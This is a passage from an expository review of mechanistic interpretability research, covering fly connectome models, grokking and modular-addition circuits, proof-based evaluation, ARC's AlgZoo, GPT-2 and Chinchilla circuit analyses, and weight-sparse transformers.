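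By Wentworth's definition, the transistor-level simulation is already a mechanistic model, and it can predict what will happen if any transistor breaks. But it did not provide the understanding that people usually hope to get from such a model. It also ran at only about 1,000 clock cycles per second, too slow to play a game for any reasonable time. A list of one chip's transistors is of little help with a chip that has a different layout, whereas knowledge of registers, clocks and adders carries over much better because other processors have them too.

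The initial work of understanding a system therefore includes finding the right concepts as well as collecting data. Neuroscientists have to discover the concepts that fit a brain, whereas the 6502's designers had theirs before the chip existed. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, had already predicted that better tools would shift the main difficulty in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it.

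### Whether a chip is a fair substitute for a brain

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that evolution did not design brains the way engineers design processors. Neurons are slower and far more complicated than transistors, they have many more inputs, and huge numbers work in parallel. They reply that the chip should be the easier case, since it is small, has one type of part and always behaves the same way under the same conditions, so a method that fails on it can hardly be trusted on a brain.

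This reply is convincing for methods that claim to find structure in any complex system, but weaker for lesions. A processor is built to run any program, so different games share most of its circuits, while an animal may have neurons that serve only one purpose. Killing the worm's touch neurons did reveal what they were for. Unlike the chip experiment, Chalfie and Sulston's work began with a function to test, which the wiring and shape of the cells had suggested. Stroking a worm with a hair also tests little besides touch, whereas starting a video game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

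### Fly wiring and a guess about its purpose

Research on the fruit fly shows how much a good hypothesis can add to a wiring map. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as they are in the fly's visual system. They took the sign of each connection from studies of the chemicals and receptors involved. The wiring does not show how quickly each type of neuron reacts, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers.

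They assumed that the circuit's task was to detect motion, and set the numbers by training the network to estimate movement in video clips, without using any recordings from fly neurons. They repeated the training 50 times, because different settings might solve the task equally well, and compared the ten best networks with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types respond more strongly to light increasing or decreasing, and the typical prediction of these ten networks was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones. They made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for a cell type called Tm4.

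Lappalainen and colleagues then found that training on the task and the detailed wiring were both necessary. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers instead of trained ones, the network still predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but not which direction of motion they prefer. When trained on the task but given only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

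The fly model did much better than the worm's wiring simulation, but it was tested mainly on what kind of stimulus a cell prefers, while the worm simulation was tested on how strongly each neuron responds to each other neuron. The fly model also leaves out neuropeptides and electrical synapses, which may matter less for detecting motion than for other behaviours.

Training on the task left some details undetermined. For the T4c cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies, the 50 trained networks formed three groups: one preferred upward motion, one preferred downward motion, and one had no preference. The upward group performed only slightly better on the task, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two. A single measurement of T4c in a fly would be enough to identify the right group, and networks in that group also have the correct light and dark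 preferences for two of the cells that feed into T4c.

The researchers chose a circuit that biologists had studied for decades and already knew was involved in detecting motion. When a circuit's purpose is unknown, someone has to guess it first. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) did this for six other cell types in the fly's visual system. He predicted from their connections that they respond to the orientation of lines and edges and help the fly recognise shapes, and he proposed experiments to test these predictions.

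Without such experiments, the same wiring can support opposite conclusions. Studies that count steps through the fly's connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* simulates activity on the wiring and finds that stimulating one small group of neurons has little effect on the rest. Deciding between these conclusions will require stimulating neurons in living flies, as Randi and colleagues did in worms.

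## A small network that adds: a nearly complete explanation and its later corrections

The fly model worked partly because researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion. An artificial network trained on arithmetic is an easier case because researchers know its task exactly and can read and change every number inside it. In 2022 Neel Nanda worked out almost completely how one small network adds. Other researchers then spent nearly three years finding out how far his explanation applies to similar networks.

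### A delayed jump in accuracy

Modular addition works like a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and you subtract 113 from any larger sum, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

In *Grokking* (January 2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers that learned tables of operations like this one. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, the team trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of this half right within 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little improvement on the other half until step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get that half right. The team called this delayed success grokking.

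The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of reorderings of five objects, when the training set was about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time available, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

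Nanda took up the puzzle as independent research a few months after leaving the AI company Anthropic (Nanda, *Interlude*). Nanda and Lieberum published an explanation, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022, seven months after the OpenAI report. Nanda, Chan and colleagues published a fuller version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in 2023.

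Their main network was a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights, four attention heads and 512 neurons, the units that work on each position separately. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add modulo 113. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

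### Adding numbers as angles

The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With k = 1 the numbers sit around a circle in their usual order, and with k = 2 each step covers twice the angle. To add two angles x and y, the attention heads and neurons multiply cosines and sines, following the school formulas

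cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y  and  sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is the sum over a few frequencies of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network outputs the candidate with the highest total.

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. The frequencies 1, 2 and 3 give the following scores.

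| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only about 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. The gap grows to 3.5 with all three frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the others.

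With a single frequency, the right answer modulo 113 scores only about 0.002 higher than the closest wrong one. At k = 14, for example, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998. Adding k = 35 rules out that candidate, which scores −0.99 at the new frequency, but a candidate 16 away still scores above 0.96 at both. That candidate scores below zero at a third frequency, 52. The network used these three frequencies and two others, 41 and 42.

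### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and his co-authors looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable in the weights that turn numbers into activations, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. The cosine formula above, with a separate weight for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

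Patterns like these could still be by-products, as the rhythms in the microprocessor were, so the team also tested the explanation by ablation, splitting the network's scores into waves and setting chosen frequencies to zero. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

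The lower loss also shows that the explanation is incomplete. A full account would reproduce the network's small errors, but the cosine formula describes a slightly better network. In a later self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says there were details he and his colleagues never fully understood. He regards the work mainly as proof that people can reverse-engineer a trained network, and thinks others overrate the algorithm they found. He also notes that a small network with a clean mathematical task was an unusually easy case.

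### Progress before the jump

Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for them at earlier stages of training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those five are removed. If the network has only memorised its examples, excluded loss should stay low, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

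For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, but excluded loss rose steadily and restricted loss began to fall. The network was relying more and more on the algorithm, even for pairs it had already memorised. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the memorised solution, and performance on new pairs improved sharply. Someone watching only the accuracy curve would have missed the gradual progress before this improvement.

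Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot predict when the jump will come. The measures also depend on frequencies that the team identified in the finished network, although a variant that tries all 56 frequencies avoids this. The role of weight decay is less certain too. The team's networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), but the million-step example from Power and colleagues used no weight decay. One proposed explanation is that instabilities in training can have a similar effect.

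In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues turned the account into predictions. They proposed that a memorising circuit competes with one that runs the general algorithm, and that weight decay favours whichever produces the same scores with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general algorithm does not. A network that has generalised should therefore go back to memorising if training continues on a much smaller set of examples. With a set of intermediate size, the delayed improvement should stop partway. Experiments confirmed both predictions, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic networks. According to the review, the size of the starting weights controls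 whether grokking occurs.

The explanation helped researchers understand training, but it was almost useless for predicting the network's answers. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run it on all of them and save the answers. In the investment formula, b was already close to zero for that task.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock. It needs multiplication, which attention heads can provide. Some of their networks had attention fixed at constant values and still learned to add perfectly. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The researchers called this algorithm the Pizza.

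On a 12-hour dial, 11 + 3 and 5 + 9 both give 2. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies towards 1 o'clock, and the midpoint between 5 and 9 lies towards 7 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum.

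This weakness appears in the scores. At each frequency, the Pizza's score is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In the example modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 give 2. With all three frequencies, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 3 for either pair. The Pizza gives it 3 for 1 + 1 but only 1.75 for 3 + 6, where the nearest rivals score 0.22. The answer is still correct, with less than half the lead.

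To test this formula, the researchers removed all but one circle from a network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network added correctly 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three, while a Clock network with three circles was always right. Extra circles therefore do more for a Pizza network than widen the correct answer's lead over the others. They also help it add numbers that are opposite on one circle, because those numbers are usually not opposite on another.

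The researchers then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. Networks with little of it learned the Pizza, but above a fairly sharp threshold they learned the Clock instead. This threshold was higher for wider networks. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These shares may not apply to ordinary transformers, since most of the networks had weakened attention.

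These findings showed that Nanda's explanation carried over to similar networks less well than his five matching runs had suggested, not that he had misread his own network. All five runs used the same architecture, and an architectural change that doesn't affect accuracy can still change the algorithm the network learns.

### One account for many networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of actions in which doing one after another always amounts to a single action in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all groups in the same way. On their account, a network represents each action as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices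 are rotations, so this reduces to the cosine formula.

By the researchers' own figures, the account explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in scores in eight networks that added modulo 113 or 118. It explained much less for other mathematical groups, with 46 to 68 per cent in three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon and 59 per cent in one trained on reorderings of five objects.

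Dashiell Stander and colleagues later trained networks under the same conditions on reorderings and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. A coset is a set of elements that differ only by members of a smaller group. For example, 1 and 4 form a coset modulo 6 because they leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Well before anyone proposed the matrix account, Power and colleagues had published a picture in which the output weights for reorderings clustered by coset. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard Stander's result as refuting the claim that networks solve every group through matrices.

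They propose cosets as the common element instead, starting from the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second. Only 10 meets both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 113 is prime, so it can't be split this way.

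A network can get a similar effect from numbers that are close together on one of its circles. On the circle for k = 14, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, followed by 16 and 97. A neuron at this frequency that responds to a sum of 0 responds almost as strongly when the sum is one of these four numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer gets strong support at every frequency.

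They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds the cosine scores for m randomly chosen frequencies modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will lead every rival by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, which fits the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this slow growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, for both prime and composite moduli.

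The account assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. The researchers checked this for addition in networks of up to four layers, but they only conjecture that it extends to all groups. The account covers more networks because it describes each one in less detail. It treats the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan, so it does not show that a Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers. A researcher who needs to know where a particular network is weak still has to find out how that network combines its inputs.

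### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The share of variation that a formula explains is a weak test of an explanation, because the unexplained part may be harmless or may cause all of the network's mistakes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high bound.

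They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies whatever the head attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the input is one 50 and three 49s, the head gives about 53 per cent of its attention to the 50 and the rest to the 49s.

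There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, if the order of the numbers makes almost no difference, a proof can cover many inputs at once by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers and allowing for the small effect of order.

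| What the proof uses | Calculations, approximately | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network, and the small effect of order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation of how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with two sets of weights reduced to simpler forms | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The 95.3 per cent guarantee takes about four million times fewer calculations than checking every input. The networks are almost always right, but the shortest proofs guarantee a much lower accuracy. A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the most harmful values, so ablating those parts is not enough. Small leftover errors in several parts may largely cancel in practice, but unless someone can show why, the proof must assume that they all push towards a wrong answer. In some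 versions the guarantee fell to 0.0003 per cent.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, and works on mechanistic explanations from other methods. But the method is strict, so when a proof gives a poor guarantee, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about the main mechanism and leave out a harmless remainder. Gross and colleagues describe such unstructured errors, which compound from one part to the next, as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

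### AlgZoo: small networks without full explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, asks for an estimate instead of a guarantee. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had tried hard to understand another, with 432 weights, and failed. ARC lists modular addition in *AlgZoo* among earlier attempts at full understanding, but considers the field far from fully understanding the networks in this collection. Nanda's network was more than 500 times larger than the 432-weight network, so the two groups were using different standards.

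ARC regards an explanation of a network as a way to estimate how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. An estimate can be as crude as guessing 10 per cent accuracy for a network that chooses among ten positions, without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare an estimate's error with the error from sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes.

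The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no fact that someone has to check in the weights adds one bit to the total, if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC claims full understanding only if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that only lists the weights would fail this test.

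Most of ARC's work was on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest reads two numbers, has ten weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output is linear within each of a few regions, so the researchers could check each region. They checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size, which together account for 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits. In two other regions, a pair of coefficients had to match to within one part in 2,048, which adds 22 bits. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches what training had to select, so ARC counts this network as understood.

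The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the same approach requires too much computation for larger networks. The network with 32 weights reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC could still explain it by using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers and identifies the second-largest correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others compute the largest number when one particular position is left out. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the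 trained network have much denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those in their own design. They also had no good way to track the errors in their approximations, so they could not turn what they knew into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can reach such a standard for large networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding as a goal but concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures. A commenter replied that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network, and therefore knowing all of its detail. That objection is about certainty, but ARC requires only an estimate at least as good as sampling.

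Sampling is hard to beat because it takes little computation and requires no understanding of the network. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications. An ordinary laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second, enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling becomes less efficient when mistakes are rare. For the ten-weight network, it would take tens of thousands of runs to match an estimate that ARC obtained with a handful of calculations, and estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs would take billions of runs. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its researchers had beaten sampling on the ten-weight network and roughly matched it on the 32-weight network.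 They said that matching it on the 432-weight network would be a major breakthrough, and published the problem as an open challenge.

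## GPT-2 small: years of work on one language model

GPT-2 small has roughly 120 million weights, more than 250,000 times as many as the 432-weight network that ARC could not explain. OpenAI released it in February 2019 as the smallest of its GPT-2 language models, which predict the next token. Nobody can yet explain the whole model, so researchers choose one behaviour at a time and look for the circuit that produces it. The model writes badly by today's standards, but it is free to download, runs on a laptop and never changes, so each team can build on what earlier teams found.

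### Completing a repeated phrase

One of the best-understood mechanisms in such models continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in December 2021, in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no other components. They called the heads that complete the phrase "induction heads".

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another list, called a key, at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position.

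Suppose a story begins "Anna Petrova opened the letter", and "Anna" appears again a page later. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each word is one token. When the model processes "Petrova", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the word just before it and adds a record to the activations at "Petrova" that the previous word was "Anna". At the second "Anna", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions with this record. The best match is "Petrova", so the head attends there, copies the word's identity and raises the score of "Petrova" as the next word. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head uses the record written by the earlier head.

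None of these steps depends on what the words mean, so the mechanism also works on nonsense. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used this to test heads on a random sequence of tokens, repeated. They checked whether, during the repeat, a head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and whether it raised that token's score. They found heads that did both in transformers of many sizes.

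A model's ability to copy random sequences appears partway through training, at the same time as its induction heads. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects that this coincidence doesn't help anyone predict what future systems will do, and that researchers studied induction heads because they were easy to study. The objection about forecasting is fair, but knowledge of induction heads did help researchers with a harder problem in GPT-2 small, where they found the same heads in a circuit that does not complete repeated phrases.

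### Choosing between Mary and John

The harder problem was to explain why GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these into seven groups. The team, at the non-profit Redwood Research, published its results in November 2022, nearly four years after the model's release.

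The researchers generated 100,000 sentences of this kind from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on it, probably lower because the right name had to score higher than every other token, not only the wrong name.

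To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. In the original run, they then replaced one head's output with its output from the copy, but only along the direct route to a chosen later part of the network. They measured how much this shrank the gap between the two scores. They started from the final answer and worked backwards.

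At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply similar information less directly. Previous-token heads have marked "went" as the word after "John", so at the second "John" the induction heads attend to "went". In a repeated phrase, this would help to predict "went" again. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to where it first appeared.

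At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". Both the name and its position contribute to this shift, but the position matters more. The name-mover heads give an average of 59 per cent of their attention to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

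The other two groups are negative name movers and backup name movers. The two negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that this protects the model from heavy penalties when it is confidently wrong. The eight backup name movers normally do little to raise the right name's score, and the researchers found them only after disabling the main name movers.

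### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by ablating every attention head outside it. They replaced each one's activations with an average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. The gap between the scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87 per cent of it.

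A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still lack a mechanism the model uses. If two separate sets of heads each did the whole job, a circuit containing only one of them would score perfectly. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole group, but a search for the worst selection found cases where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the 87 per cent is weak evidence that the list of heads is right.

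The researchers also included only attention heads in the circuit, and all the neurons kept running normally during the tests. Removing any one layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task, so the neurons contribute something that the circuit doesn't describe. The researchers also didn't explain how the S-inhibition heads select where to attend.

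The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. The researchers tried passages that mention Mary again before John hands anything over, for example by adding "Mary had a good day". The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for ordinary sentences. When the extra mention was of John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also didn't fully understand the examples, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the sentences they had analysed.

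### Heads that compensate for missing ones

When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the gap between the scores shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their function. Four of these eight backup heads closely resemble the ordinary name movers. The other four vary in behaviour, and one normally seems to copy the subject of a clause.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is a serious problem for ablation. In the microprocessor experiment, disabling a transistor suggested specialised functions that did not exist. Here, disabling the heads that produce the answer makes them look unimportant, so someone who relied on ablation alone would have left the most important heads out of the circuit.

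Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backup parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar self-repair in language models trained without it.

Later that year Callum McDougall and colleagues explained one of the negative heads in GPT-2 small. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score, which makes the model less likely to copy words when it shouldn't. The finding applied to ordinary text, not only to sentences about Mary and John. It also explains part of the self-repair. When the name movers are switched off, "Mary" has a lower score, so the negative head reduces it less, which offsets some of the damage.

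Self-repair has made some researchers less hopeful about explaining whole models. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* had expected that people could give fairly reliable answers about a network even without a proof, but wrote that self-repair and negative heads make this hard in practice as well as in theory.

### The same methods on a much larger model

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, is nearly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at the company published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of a circuit involved in answering multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. Smaller versions of the model could not do this. The version with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, but reached 32 per cent when the researchers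 scored it on the text of the answers. The 70-billion version chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time. The team studied only how the model gets from a known answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

The methods developed on small models still worked, although Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues described the engineering as "a massive infra pain". They found that 32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons together accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the team copied these 45 components' activations from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter. Some heads, which the team calls content gatherers, collect information from the text of the right answer. Correct-letter heads use that information to find the answer's label and copy its letter to the output.

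The team then tried to work out what the correct-letter heads recognise. They reduced the relevant queries and keys to three numbers each without harming performance, and guessed that these numbers represent an item's place in a list. If so, the explanation should still hold when the labels change.

The three-number description held for some changes of format and failed for others. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, the description recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have explained. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct-letter heads apparently contributed nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both general information about order and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues could not say how the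 heads would respond to a mixture such as 1, 2, C, D.

The Chinchilla team also found effects it could not explain. Two of the components with the largest direct influence on the answer had much less influence when the team replaced their activations and let the rest of the network respond. Results for individual letters were also confusing, and the team suspected that backup behaviour like that in GPT-2 small had distorted them. The team had found the important components in a huge model, but could describe what they do only for a narrow set of questions.

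### Training a model to be easier to understand

Training a network differently can make it easier to understand. In an ordinary network, each neuron has thousands of connections and usually takes part in many unrelated computations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

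The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all of the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily serve many purposes at once.

Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They ablated everything outside the circuit by fixing it at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

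The circuit for closing a quotation is simple, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections. It must end a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the model could still close quotations when only this circuit was kept, but not when the circuit's connections were deleted.

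Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one bracket. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the model made it. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, so the finding from the sparse model also applied to networks that nobody had trained to be interpretable.

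The team picked three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending roughly one researcher-day on each. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the work, writes that circuits found this way are "often simple enough to fully understand with a day's work". He compares them with the Mary and John circuit, which has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and doesn't account for the neurons. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team built new models whereas Wang's team had to explain an existing one.

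Sparse models shift some of the effort from researchers to computers. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at prediction. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and OpenAI notes that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

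The researchers therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change to the signal for how a line of code should end had a weaker effect. If bridges work for more complicated behaviours, what researchers learn from a sparse model could be useful for models that people actually run.

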